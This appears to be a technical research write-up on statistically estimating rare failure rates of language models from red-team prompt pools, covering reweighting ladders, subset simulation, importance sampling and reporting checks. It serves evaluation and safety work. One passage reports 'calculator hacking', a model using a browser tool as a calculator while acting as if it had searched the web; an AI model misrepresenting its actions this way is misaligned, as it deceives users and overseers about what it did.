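To build a masking ladder, we hide a growing share of each red-team prompt's tokens and let a language model trained on natural prompts fill the gaps. With two of the eight words hidden, the pirate prompt might become "Pretend you are a student selling paint remover." With four hidden, it might become the prompt in the table, and with six, "How much are a dozen eggs these days?" The filled-in words fit the text around them.

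We still don't know the density of a refilled prompt. Its probability is a sum over every red-team prompt it could have started from, and each term includes that starting prompt's unknown probability under $q$. We therefore need a classifier for every step, as in ordinary TRE.

A masking ladder also doesn't quite reach natural use. Even when every word is masked, the filling model writes the new text, which has the same length as the original red-team prompt. If the pool consists of 300-token role-plays, the ladder's final distribution is 300-token text in a natural style, which may still be far from real user prompts.

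For language models that generate text by unmasking, *Discrete Adjoint Matching* (2026) gives the log ratio between two models as a sum over the unmasking steps. The formula applies to a single order of unmasking, and an eight-word prompt has 40,320 orders if the model reveals one word at a time. We could weight each recorded sequence of steps instead of each prompt. The average would still be correct, but the weights would usually be more uneven. This approach would only help if both ends of the ladder were unmasking models.

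Paraphrasing in stages is simpler. We ask a language model to rewrite each red-team prompt to sound slightly more like something a user would type, then repeat this on the result. The pirate prompt might pass through the version in the table and end as "whats a good stain remover". The paraphrases don't have to make the target model fail, since we use them only to estimate the ratio.

The paraphrasing model has its own style, which can make the middle of the ladder easy to distinguish from both ends. Paraphrases also keep the topic of the original. A pool of adversarial prompts about weapons would become politely worded questions about weapons, but most natural prompts are about other topics. Building a second ladder down from the natural prompts wouldn't fix this by itself, because the prompts would still have to cover the same topics where the two ladders meet.

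### Searches with a graded penalty

We can also run the red-team search several times with different penalties for improbable text. Each run produces a pool of real attacks, and a heavier penalty should bring the pool closer to natural prompts. Hardy and colleagues varied such a penalty to study the trade-off between the text's probability and the failure rate, but they didn't use the resulting pools as intermediate distributions.

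In theory, the ratios on this ladder have a very simple form. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, study models trained to maximise a reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. They prove that the ideal models for different penalties are all geometric mixtures of the reference model and one trained model. Applied to an attacker that writes prompts, the ideal distribution is

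$$q_\lambda(x) = \frac{\hat p(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}}{C_\lambda},$$

where $\hat p$ is a language model of natural prompts, $r(x)$ is the attacker's reward, $\lambda$ is larger when the penalty is weaker, and $C_\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The log ratio between two rungs is then the difference in $\lambda$ times the reward, plus a constant. A logistic regression with the reward as its only feature could estimate it.

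Real attackers won't follow this formula closely, because training stops before the optimum and an attacker may settle on a few jailbreaks that attackers with a different penalty never find. We can check the formula by giving the classifier the full text as well as the reward. If that improves its held-out loss, the reward alone isn't enough. As with masking, the ladder ends at a model of natural prompts, so we still need a final comparison with the log.

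### Interpolating next-token scores

An explicit density is possible if we fine-tune one language model on natural prompts and another on red-team prompts. Call their probabilities $\hat p$ and $\hat q$. At each token, we blend the logits of the two models with a share $\lambda$ from the red-team model, which is the same as taking a weighted geometric average of their probabilities:

$$\pi_\lambda(x_t\mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\hat p(x_t\mid x_{<t})^{1-\lambda}\,\hat q(x_t\mid x_{<t})^{\lambda}}{Z_\lambda(x_{<t})},$$
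$$Z_\lambda(x_{<t}) = \sum_v \hat p(v\mid x_{<t})^{1-\lambda}\,\hat q(v\mid x_{<t})^{\lambda}.$$

The sum is easy to compute because it runs only over the tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. We sample one token, add it to the prompt and repeat. The probability of the finished prompt is the product of its token probabilities. Liu and colleagues use the same blend to adjust how strongly a model is aligned, and they say that running both models doubles the time and memory needed for sampling.

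The geometric average of the two models over whole prompts is proportional to $\hat p(x)^{1-\lambda}\hat q(x)^\lambda$ and needs only one normalizing constant. Averaging per token gives a different distribution because it divides by a different $Z_\lambda$ after every prefix. $Z_\lambda$ is 1 when the models agree about the next token and smaller when they disagree, so dividing by it gives more weight to prompts that pass through prefixes where the models disagree.

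Suppose the natural model starts a prompt with "How" 90% of the time and "Pretend" 10% of the time, and the red-team model does the reverse. After "How", both models always continue with "do". After "Pretend", the natural model continues with "to" 90% of the time and "you" 10% of the time, and the red-team model does the reverse. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the per-token blend starts half its prompts with "Pretend". The exact average over both words does so only 37.5% of the time, because it accounts for the difference between the models' second-word probabilities after "Pretend".

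Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, show the effect in one small example with GPT-2. They multiplied its probabilities after "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", either per token or over whole completions. The per-token version gave relatively too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". Across 200 completions, the whole-completion scores had a correlation of 0.958 with GPT-2's own scores after "My favorite physicist and author is", compared with 0.090 for the per-token scores.

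The per-token distributions are still valid waymarks as long as we include the normalisers when calculating prompt probabilities. If $Z_\lambda$ is typically 0.95 at each token, leaving it out changes the probability of a 200-token prompt by a factor of about 28,500.

Sampling from the exact average is harder. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) sample from distributions of the form $\hat p(x)e^{-\lambda\phi(x)}$, where $\phi$ is any score for a whole text. Setting $\phi = \ln(\hat p/\hat q)$ would give the exact average. Their method cuts a text, regenerates the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version according to its score. They find the unknown constant for each $\lambda$ by solving a set of equations that combines all the samples. They demonstrated the method on a small language model that writes children's stories, with readability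 and log probability as scores. Yang and colleagues later found that this kind of sampler worked for moderately rare events but never produced events with verified probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, because small edits seldom reach an isolated kind of text.

Interpolating between the two models doesn't improve the estimated ratio between them, no matter how we sample. The waymark densities cancel exactly and leave $\hat p(x)/\hat q(x)$, which we could have calculated without them, so any error in the two models remains. The waymarks are still useful, for example to generate training data for TRE's classifiers or to test TRE on a ratio we already know.

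### Measuring failures along the path

Another use of intermediate distributions is to measure the failure rate where failures are common and extrapolate to where they are rare. Pernice and Aranguri (2026) did this for a model's outputs, keeping the prompts fixed. They blended the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of an "abliterated" version, modified to remove its tendency to refuse.

For each harmful prompt, they started near the original model and moved towards the abliterated one in steps of 0.05, sampling ten outputs per step, until the model complied at least half the time. They then moved back, sampling 13 to 100 outputs per step, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate, and extended the line to the original model.

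Among HarmBench prompts that Qwen hadn't complied with in 100 attempts, the task was to predict which would succeed at least once in 100,000. Extrapolation distinguished the prompts that would succeed from the rest as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many outputs. It also beat importance sampling that drew only from the abliterated model.

Because the measure was AUC, this is good evidence that extrapolation can rank prompts by risk, but weaker evidence that it estimates the rates accurately. Reichherzer and colleagues checked the rates more directly in one example. A line through four hand-picked points came within a factor of about 2.5 of two directly counted failure rates, which they attribute partly to luck.

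There is no general reason for the line to be straight. Along the path, the log odds between two tokens after the same text change linearly with $\lambda$, but as Reichherzer and colleagues point out, this doesn't make the log failure rate linear. For the exact whole-sequence average, the curvature of the log failure rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}_\lambda[L \mid \text{failure}] - \mathrm{Var}_\lambda[L], \qquad L = \ln\frac{\hat q(x)}{\hat p(x)}.$$

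The line is straight only if $L$ varies as much among failures as among all samples. Suppose the original model fails in one way once in a million attempts and in another way once in 100,000, but the modified model fails only in the first way. Measurements near the modified model would then predict one failure in a million, when the original model's true rate is 11 times higher.

One could try the same method on prompts by generating them at several values of $\lambda$, running the target model on them, and extrapolating the failure rate to $\lambda=0$. This would avoid weights, but it is untested. It would also estimate the failure rate under the model of natural prompts, which may differ from the rate in real use.

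It is also better to space the rungs by KL divergence from the base model than by equal steps in the blending coefficient. Reichherzer and colleagues found that equal steps had very different effects for different fine-tuned versions of a model. When they plotted failure rates against KL divergence instead, the curves for six versions roughly lined up over four orders of magnitude. We can estimate KL divergence from token probabilities without judging any outputs.

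### Why pooling whole prompts doesn't work

Making waymarks by pooling complete prompts from both sets does not help measure the size of the gap between the sets. If the first pool has 10% red-team prompts, the second 20% and so on, every prompt is readable and neighbouring pools are very hard to tell apart, but neither property provides information about the gap.

If $a$ is the red-team share, the ratio between natural use and the pool is the defensive-mixture weight with $L = 1-a$:

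$$\frac{w}{(1-a)w+a}.$$

For a red-team prompt whose weight $w$ is tiny, this is almost exactly $w/a$, so the first step contains the whole unknown weight and the later steps contain only the proportions we chose. The table shows some of the ten steps for a red-team prompt with a log weight of −20, assuming an ideal classifier can separate the original sets almost perfectly.

| Red-team share | Best AUC between the pools | Log ratio of the prompt |
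|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.55 | −17.7 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.55 | −0.69 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.55 | −0.41 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.55 | −0.11 |

The nine later steps always add up to −2.3 nats, whether the log weight is −20 or −200, so the first step contributes the rest. That step's AUC is low only because 90% of the pool is natural prompts. The classifier can still recognise the other 10% perfectly, so the density-chasm problem remains.

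Starting with a much smaller red-team share doesn't help. To reduce the first step to 2 nats, the share would have to be $e^{-18}$, or one red-team prompt for every 66 million natural ones. If we had a log of that many natural prompts, we could instead search it directly for prompts like the red team's.

The prompts themselves must change from one intermediate distribution to the next. On the exact geometric path, for example, the log ratio between neighboring distributions is the same fraction of the full log ratio for every prompt, up to an additive constant.

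### Testing a ladder

Before using a ladder, we should check its steps, its position between the two endpoints, and how much the weights depend on its construction.

One way to check the steps is to train a classifier on each neighbouring pair and measure its AUC on held-out prompts. As in the overlap check, all versions of the same original prompt should stay in the same split. By the normal approximation, an AUC between about 0.6 and 0.9 corresponds to a gap of 0.1 to 1.6 nats, which is a reasonable range. If the AUC is higher, the ladder needs another rung between that pair. Pooling and a good ladder can both pass this check, so it isn't enough by itself.

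Next, we compare every rung with both the natural and the red-team prompts. Splicing often fails this test because its middle rungs are easy to distinguish from both ends. We can't detect pooling from AUC, which rises smoothly from 0.5 to 1 against the natural prompts as the red-team share grows. To detect it, we can train one classifier on the two original sets and plot its scores for each rung. Pooling produces two separate clumps whose sizes change from rung to rung, while a useful ladder has prompts that fill the space between them. As with any telescoping estimate, we should also compare the scores that each classifier in the chain gives the red-team prompts with those it gives its own training data.

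The classifier's design can also limit the scores. The survey *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) describes analyses of transformer classifiers in which too much internal normalisation made the log ratio level off. If all the red-team prompts get nearly the same score at one step, we should try a different classifier before changing the ladder.

Finally, we should build a second ladder in a different way, for example by paraphrasing instead of masking, and compare its log weights with the first ladder's on the same prompts. The comparison matters most for the prompts with the largest weights, where differences of more than 1.1 nats are too large if we want the failure rate to within a factor of three. The second ladder should use a different language model to write its intermediate prompts, because otherwise both ladders may share the first model's quirks.

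A ladder between two random halves of the natural-use log is a useful extra check, because the true density ratio is 1 for every prompt. If a method gives weights far from 1 here, its ladder construction or its classifiers are faulty. Passing is weaker evidence that the method works, because two halves of the same log are much easier to connect than a log and a red-team pool.

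## Drawing new prompts through intermediate distributions

Reweighting keeps the red team's prompts and estimates how much each one should count. If we can still query the model, we can generate new prompts instead. We start with prompts drawn from natural use and move them towards failure in small steps, measuring how much the probability falls at each step. No single weight then has to account for the whole difference between natural use and failure, and we don't need to know the red team's distribution $q$.

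### Subset simulation

Au and Beck (2001), in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation*, developed this approach for engineering problems such as a five-storey building in an earthquake. They write a small failure probability as a product of larger ones. For a language model, suppose a severity score $s(x)$ measures how close the response to prompt $x$ comes to failure. Let $F_1$ be the set of prompts whose score reaches a low threshold, $F_2$ the set that reaches a higher one, and so on up to $F_m$, the failures. Each set contains the next, so the failure rate is

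$$\mu = P(F_1)\prod_{j=2}^{m} P(F_j\mid F_{j-1}).$$

With populations of 1,000 prompts, the method works like this:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts from the natural distribution, run the model on them and score the responses.
2. Set the threshold at the score that the top 10% reach, and keep those 100 prompts.
3. Make small random changes to the kept prompts, rejecting any change that takes the score below the threshold, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
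4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 10% of the population fails, then record the share that fails.

Step 3 uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk whose samples eventually follow a chosen distribution, here natural use restricted to prompts above the threshold. If we are as likely to propose a change from $x$ to $x'$ as the reverse, we accept it with probability $\min(1, p(x')/p(x))$, provided the score stays above the threshold. This rule keeps prompts in proportion to their probability $p$ under natural use.

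Suppose four rounds each keep 10% of the prompts, and 30% of the last population fails. The estimated failure rate is

$$0.1^4 \times 0.3 = 0.00003,$$

or 30 failures per million natural prompts. Estimating this rate to within 10% by direct sampling would take about 3.3 million prompts. The simulation uses five populations of 1,000, and 100 prompts carry over each time, so it needs only 4,600 model calls.

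However, 4,600 calls give a less accurate estimate, with a relative error of about 20% even if the prompts within each population are independent. Getting the error down to 10% would take populations of 3,800 and about 17,600 calls, still 190 times fewer than direct sampling. In practice the random walk produces prompts that resemble one another. If three of them were as informative as one independent prompt, the number of calls would rise to about 45,000.

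The savings in samples grow as failures become rarer, because each tenfold drop in probability requires only one more population. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that estimating a probability of one in 100,000 takes about 100,000 samples with populations of 20,000, compared with 10 million for direct sampling.

*Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) explains that keeping too small a share in each round makes every round a rare-event problem of its own, while keeping too large a share requires too many rounds. Most studies keep 10%, a step of 2.3 nats. In the example, the whole gap between natural prompts and natural failures is 10.4 nats.

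### Annealed importance sampling

Subset simulation discards every prompt below the threshold. Annealed importance sampling, which Neal proposed in *Annealed Importance Sampling*, moves gradually towards the target instead and gives each run a weight. The natural distribution is $p_0$, and the intermediate distributions give more and more emphasis to severe responses:

$$p_l(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\lambda_l s(x)}, \qquad 0=\lambda_0<\lambda_1<\dots<\lambda_{L-1}.$$

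The last distribution, $p_L$, is proportional to $p(x)f(x)$, so it contains only natural failures.

*Annealed importance sampling for Ising models with mixed boundary conditions* (2022) sets out the procedure. We draw a prompt $x_0$ from $p_0$, move it with a random-walk step designed for $p_1$, move the result with a step designed for $p_2$, and so on. Before each move, we record the ratio between the next distribution and the current one. Leaving out the unknown normalising constants, the product of these ratios is

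$$w = \left[\prod_{l=1}^{L-1} e^{(\lambda_l-\lambda_{l-1})\,s(x_{l-1})}\right] f(x_{L-1})\,e^{-\lambda_{L-1}s(x_{L-1})}.$$

The average of $w$ over many runs estimates the failure rate. The probability $p(x)$ cancels in every ratio, and we chose $s$ and the $\lambda$ values, so we can calculate the weights without training a classifier. Telescoping evaluates every ratio on the same red-team prompt, whereas here the prompt changes from one distribution to the next.

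The average is correct even if the random walk is too slow to settle at each step, as long as each move leaves that step's distribution unchanged, but slow movement makes the weights more uneven. When the walk mixes well, Neal recommends spacing the steps so that each one adds the same amount to the variance of the log weights. The number of steps is then close to optimal when the final variance is about 1.

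For two Gaussians 40 nats apart, crossing the gap in one step gives log weights with a variance of 80, so the usable fraction of the samples is $e^{-80}$. With 80 equal steps, each adds a variance of only 1/80, for a total of 1. The usable fraction is then $e^{-1}$, or 37%, so about 270 runs give an effective sample size of 100. At one model call per step, those runs take about 22,000 calls. This estimate assumes that a single move at each step produces a nearly independent sample, which is optimistic for prompts.

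### Testing importance sampling on known inputs

Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling on transformers with one, two and four layers, using eight input distributions, such as random English words or tokens from Python code. They drew each token independently, so they could calculate the probability of every input. The rare event was a particular token being the model's most probable next token.

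For each model and distribution, the researchers ran the model on 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true token probabilities. They then chose up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each estimation method about 65,000 model calls per token.

One of their two importance-sampling methods adjusts the probability of each input token separately, using gradients to find tokens that make the target more likely. The other uses a random walk, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together. It samples from a distribution like $p_l$ above, but weights the samples back to $p$ in a single step.

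They compared these methods with activation extrapolation, which doesn't have to find an input that causes the event. Their main version collects the model's internal activations on 65,000 random inputs and splits each activation into two parts. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the method counts how many would produce the target token. This works if the two parts are independent.

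The next table converts their mean squared log errors into typical multiplicative errors, so 5 means estimates were typically off by a factor of five. The first row shows the error from using the single best constant as the estimate for every token.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Activation extrapolation | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
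| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling did better overall, and the random walk did best on the largest model. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to interactions between tokens. But an error of a factor of five is large given that the input distribution is known exactly and each input has only 21 to 34 tokens.

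These errors would also be larger in practice. Wu and Hilton corrected each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens, which nobody would have for a real failure. The correction also adds a small constant to every estimate, so estimates of zero become positive.

Parulekar and Liu re-evaluated the benchmark with a loss that handles zeros without this correction. They found that both importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they never sampled an input that produced the token. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

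They also introduced a method that applies multilevel splitting, a close relative of subset simulation, to the model's activations. Its score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the event occurs when the score reaches zero. This score is convenient because it shows how close the model came to choosing the target token even when it chose another. The method fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations from ordinary inputs, then moves samples towards a score of zero with a gradient-guided random walk.

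When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, multilevel splitting beat all the other methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, activation extrapolation did better than multilevel splitting because its errors were mostly overestimates.

Multilevel splitting has its own source of bias because it estimates the probability under the fitted distribution of activations, and some of the activations it finds may not correspond to any possible prompt. Parulekar and Liu traced some very low estimates, mostly for hexadecimal text, to the tails of the fitted distribution. The random walk seemed to mix well enough in those cases, so running it longer wouldn't have fixed the estimates.

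The benchmark is also noisy for the rarest tokens. At a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion inputs produce only about four events, so the "true" value has a standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu found that this noise was small compared with the differences in error between tokens, but it limits what we can learn from the benchmark about the rarest events.

Neither study used natural prompts. Wu and Hilton suggest sampling inputs from a separate generative model so that tokens can depend on one another. They also point out that searching for inputs has a fundamental limit. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a particular output, but the probability of that output is easy to calculate by treating the hash as random.

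### RARETRAP and its artificial prompts

RARETRAP, the method of Eshra and colleagues, applies subset simulation to full responses from current models. It needs no access to those models' internals. It builds its artificial prompts from the token embeddings of a second model, the surrogate.

The method draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and uses fixed transformations to turn them into 40 points in the surrogate's embedding space. The token nearest to each point becomes one token of the prompt. The random walk changes the 200 numbers instead of editing the text directly, which makes it possible to change a prompt slightly while keeping track of its probability. However, nothing in the construction makes neighbouring tokens fit together as they would in an ordinary message.

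Eshra and colleagues studied two failures that waste computing time. A response can reach a token limit, usually 20,000, or become almost entirely repetitive, with a repetition score of at least 0.99 out of 1. They tested ten open-weight models for both failures, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for excessive length.

Each test began with 200 prompts. If at least 20 caused the failure, the direct count was reported and the test stopped. Otherwise, the population was increased to 1,000, and each round kept 10%. The table shows some of the results.

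| Model | Failure | Surrogate | Estimated rate | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Length | Qwen3-0.6B | 100% | 200 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Length | Itself | 30.5% | 200 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Length | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.82% | 1,900 |
| Qwen3-14B | Repetition | Itself | 0.041% | 3,700 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Repetition | Qwen3-0.6B | 4.96% | 1,900 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Repetition | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.088% | 3,700 |
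| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning effort | Length | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.31% | 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | Length | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.034% | 3,700 |

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the three intermediate thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the last population, 33.5% of responses reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate is $0.1^3 \times 0.335$, or 0.034%. If the prompts had been independent within each population, direct sampling would have needed about 28 times as many calls for the same accuracy.

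Changing the surrogate changed the estimated repetition rate for Qwen3.8-27B by a factor of 56, so Eshra and colleagues call their probabilities controlled reference measures rather than deployment rates. The probabilities can still be used to compare models if the surrogate is fixed. But the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so comparisons with models that have no such filter are hard to interpret.

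To check accuracy, Eshra and colleagues ran the simulation five times in each of four settings and compared the results with direct sampling. In every setting, the average estimate fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons covered.

Length and repetition are also unusually easy to score. For example, a response of 8,000 tokens is clearly closer to the limit than one of 800, but there is no equally obvious scale between a polite refusal and instructions for making a weapon.

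### Applying the same idea to outputs

For a fixed prompt, the same kind of resampling can estimate how often a model gives a rare response. Iterative Unalignment and ALE address this problem by changing the model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and generate many partial responses in parallel. At regular checkpoints they group similar partial responses, copy some from groups with few members, and drop some from crowded groups. They adjust the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is unbiased no matter how they form the groups.

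The choice of groups still affects precision. In one test, a small story-writing model produced toxic text about 12 times per million attempts. Grouping partial stories only by their current toxicity was less efficient than direct sampling, because the start of a story poorly predicts how toxic it will become. Grouping them by the model's internal activations at the early checkpoints made the method about twice as efficient as direct sampling.

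One of these versions had an average error of 1% over 40 runs, which overstates its accuracy because the standard deviation between runs was 1.7 times the true probability. The average of 40 runs could easily have been off by a quarter. The reference value itself came from only about 13 toxic stories in a million.

### What the approach requires

Drawing new prompts avoids estimating $q$, but it needs a graded severity score, a random walk that mixes well, and a natural distribution we can sample from.

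#### A graded severity score

If the score is only 0 or 1, there are no intermediate thresholds, and subset simulation becomes direct sampling. Possible scores include a judge's rating of the response, the model's probability of starting to comply, and the output of a classifier that reads its activations. The score doesn't have to be accurate as long as we use the real definition of failure in the last round. A poor score makes the estimate noisier, because early rounds discard prompts that will lead to failure.

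Many prompts may share the same score, for example if a judge gives whole numbers from 1 to 5. It may then be impossible to keep exactly 10%, so the product should use the share actually kept. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that ties can bias their estimates, which always assume 10%.

Because responses are random, the same prompt can get a high score once and a low score the next time. One solution is to treat the prompt and its response as a pair. A surviving prompt keeps its recorded response, and every proposed change to the prompt gets a new response. The final estimate is then the probability of failure over both prompts and responses. Rerunning a surviving prompt and replacing its score without checking the threshold would invalidate the estimate.

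#### A random walk that reaches every kind of failure

Suppose natural use in the worked example also contains a second kind of failure, at another 30 per million, that small edits can't reach from the first. If the random walk could move anywhere above the threshold, the second kind would make up 0.003% of the first population and 0.03%, 0.3%, 3% and 30% of the next four. With small edits, it can only enter through the original 1,000 natural prompts, and there is a 97% chance that none of them produces it. The simulation's estimate would then be half the true rate, even though every round appeared to work.

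In the other 3% of runs, the second kind survives every threshold and soon takes over the population. The estimate is then about 1,000 per million, when the true rate is 60 per million. This is another form of weight degeneracy, because most runs give estimates that are too low and a few give estimates that are far too high.

We can detect this by recording which original prompt each final failure descends from. If 300 failures all descend from the same two prompts, the estimate depends on those two, even though all 300 have equal weight. We should also repeat the simulation with new starting prompts and compare the kinds of failure found. Even if every run finds the same kinds, they may all have missed another, as can happen with repeated red-team searches.

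Larger changes help the walk move between kinds of failure, but they usually push the score below the threshold. Rewriting one sentence is a reasonable compromise, and we can mix these rewrites with single-word edits. Neal's method has similar trouble when kinds of failure are isolated from each other. Small early steps help because prompts can still move between kinds of failure before the weighting strongly favors severe ones.

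#### A natural distribution we can sample

A log of natural prompts is enough for the first population but not for the later ones. The random walk has to create new prompts and account for how probable they are, and we can't do either with the log alone. If we only choose prompts from the log, subset simulation finds the same failures as running the model on the whole log.

We can avoid this problem by fine-tuning a language model on the log and using it as the natural distribution. To change a prompt, we cut it at a random position and regenerate the rest, much as Dorman and colleagues do. If we choose the position without looking at the text, we can accept every new version that stays above the threshold, so we only need to sample from the model, not calculate probabilities.

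The estimated failure rate may differ from the rate in real use because it depends on a model of natural prompts. Running the overlap check on generated and logged prompts gives some idea of how well the model matches the log. Any mismatch should be much smaller than the one between natural and red-team prompts, so a classifier may be able to correct for it. But neither the check nor the correction is reliable for prompts so rare that the log contains nothing similar.

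### Where an existing red-team pool still helps

A red-team pool can help us choose the severity score. Using known failures and harmless prompts, we can test which candidate scores separate the two groups and whether near misses fall in between. A pool of only failures contains no near misses, but we can make some by weakening the attacks and rerunning the model.

Wang and colleagues built such a score from labelled examples. They represented each conversation by the internal activations of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and scored it by its closeness to known jailbreaks. They then estimated how often policy violations would occur if a chosen fraction of users were adversarial. When that fraction was at least one in 1,000, their best score gave estimates with an average error of 2.6%.

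The reference probabilities were uncertain by about 28% on average, so they can't confirm an accuracy of 2.6%. The method also multiplies its estimate by a correction, the precision of the high-scoring region divided by its recall. Wang and colleagues measure both on labelled data from the target distribution. In any such sample, this ratio equals the number of failures divided by the number of prompts in the region, so computing it already requires counting failures. The correction would be unavailable for failures too rare to appear in the labelled data.

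The experiments show that the choice of score matters. The score that worked best for recognising errors on handwritten digits did worse on jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues suggest choosing the score that best keeps harmless examples away from the failure region, as measured by a KL divergence. Across six families of scores, the ranking by this divergence had a correlation of 0.83 with the ranking by error, but six is too few to be confident in the rule.

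They also prove that, at 95% confidence, the estimate stays below 20 times the true probability throughout the simulation, provided that each round doesn't overestimate on average. The bound doesn't limit underestimates, which are the more likely error when the random walk misses a kind of failure.

The pool also helps check coverage. If the red team found a kind of failure that looks plausible in natural use but never appears in the final population, the random walk may have missed it. We can start a separate walk from a prompt that causes this kind of failure to see whether small edits connect it to the failures the simulation found.

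We can't just add red-team prompts to the population, though, because step 3 relies on its starting prompts being representative of natural use above the threshold. The added prompts will be overrepresented unless the walk runs long enough that its results no longer depend on where it started.

A safer option is to fine-tune a second language model on the pool and occasionally use it to propose a new prompt. If we can calculate each prompt's probability under both models, we can accept or reject proposals in a way that preserves the natural distribution, even if the second model is a poor copy of the pool. But the acceptance probability depends on the ratio of the proposed prompt's weight to the current prompt's weight. If the proposed prompt's log weight is 20 nats lower, we would almost never accept it.

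## Deciding whether a reweighted failure rate can be reported

Reweighting methods return a failure rate even when the data can't support one. The most convincing check is to run the same procedure on a failure whose natural rate we already know. If the procedure gets that rate badly wrong, we can still publish bounds, and often a direct count.

### A test with a known answer

The test has four steps:

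1. Pick a failure that happens at least once in 1,000 natural prompts, run the model on 50,000 natural prompts, and count. Fifty failures give the rate with a relative standard error of about 14%.
2. Aim the same red-team search at this failure and keep the pool the way the original team did. If they threw away unsuccessful attempts, throw these away too.
3. Run the whole pipeline, from the overlap check to any repairs, with every setting already fixed. The person running it shouldn't know the count.
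4. Divide the larger of the two rates by the smaller, and compare the result with a limit chosen beforehand.

One good result may be luck, so it's worth testing several failures. Even if you test ten and all fall within the limit, up to 26% of similar failures could still fall outside it, at 95% confidence.

Williams and colleagues ran a test like this on their forecasts of GPT-5.4's behaviour. They used direct sampling instead of reweighting, but the same precautions apply. They registered predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and froze the final version before looking at the production results. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases studied. That median is a poor guide to the accuracy of any one estimate, because the worst miss for GPT-5.4 was much larger. For "calculator hacking",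 in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and found 35.2.

Most of their largest errors came from differences between the test environment and production, not from changes in what users typed. Reweighted estimates can have the same errors. We run the model to measure whether a prompt causes the failure, and a missing tool or a different system prompt can change the result however good the weights are.

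The test also needs a naive baseline. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with a baseline that assumed each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Their method scored better on 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average. For reweighting, the baseline could be the geometric mean of the other test failures' rates. If the pipeline can't beat that baseline, its weights aren't adding useful information.

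We can only run this test on failures common enough to count, which are the ones that don't need reweighting. A failure with a rate of one in 1,000 should appear about ten times in a log of 10,000 prompts, while a one-in-a-million failure probably won't appear at all. Testing failures at several rates, such as one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, helps show whether the error grows as failures get rarer. If it grows from a factor of 1.5 to 3 and then to 10, I wouldn't trust the pipeline at one in a million. If it stays about the same, we have some reason to extrapolate, though the pipeline may still break down at lower rates.

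### What the report has to state

Someone who wants to judge a reweighted failure rate needs the following information:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Natural distribution | Product, dates, languages, excluded traffic, and whether each message or each user counts equally |
| Failure | Definition, judge and its error rates, model version, system prompt, tools, responses per prompt |
| Pool | Number of attempts, number kept, independent search runs, treatment of near-duplicates, divisor used |
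| Overlap | Held-out AUC and its range across search runs |
| Weights | Share at any clipping limit, largest share, ESS among failures, $\hat k$, effect of leaving out each run |
| Sensitivity | Estimates with the penalty ten times stronger and ten times weaker, and with a second ladder if the method uses one |
| Repairs | Estimates with and without each repair |
| Known-answer test | Counted and estimated rates for every failure tested, including the bad results |

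Reports of failure rates can easily omit the unit counted. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses Anthropic's Claude 2 model card, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, so the card's figures give a rate per prompt but not per response. The rate per response matters more for deployment because users receive responses. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate.

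A single rate is worth publishing only if the known-answer tests pass, the weight diagnostics show no problem, and reasonable changes to the settings keep the estimate within the accepted factor. If those changes move the estimate by a factor of three and the decision would be the same at both ends, a range is fine. If they move it by a factor of 100, there is no estimate to publish, and the middle of the range is no better than either end.

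### Why a tiny weight isn't evidence of safety

If a classifier can separate the red-team prompts from the log, it gives them tiny weights no matter how often users send such prompts. A weight of one in ten million on every red-team prompt therefore does not show that users almost never send them.

Even if users send such prompts once in 10,000 messages, a log of 1,000 messages has a 90% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the classifier gives about the same weights as it would if users never sent them.

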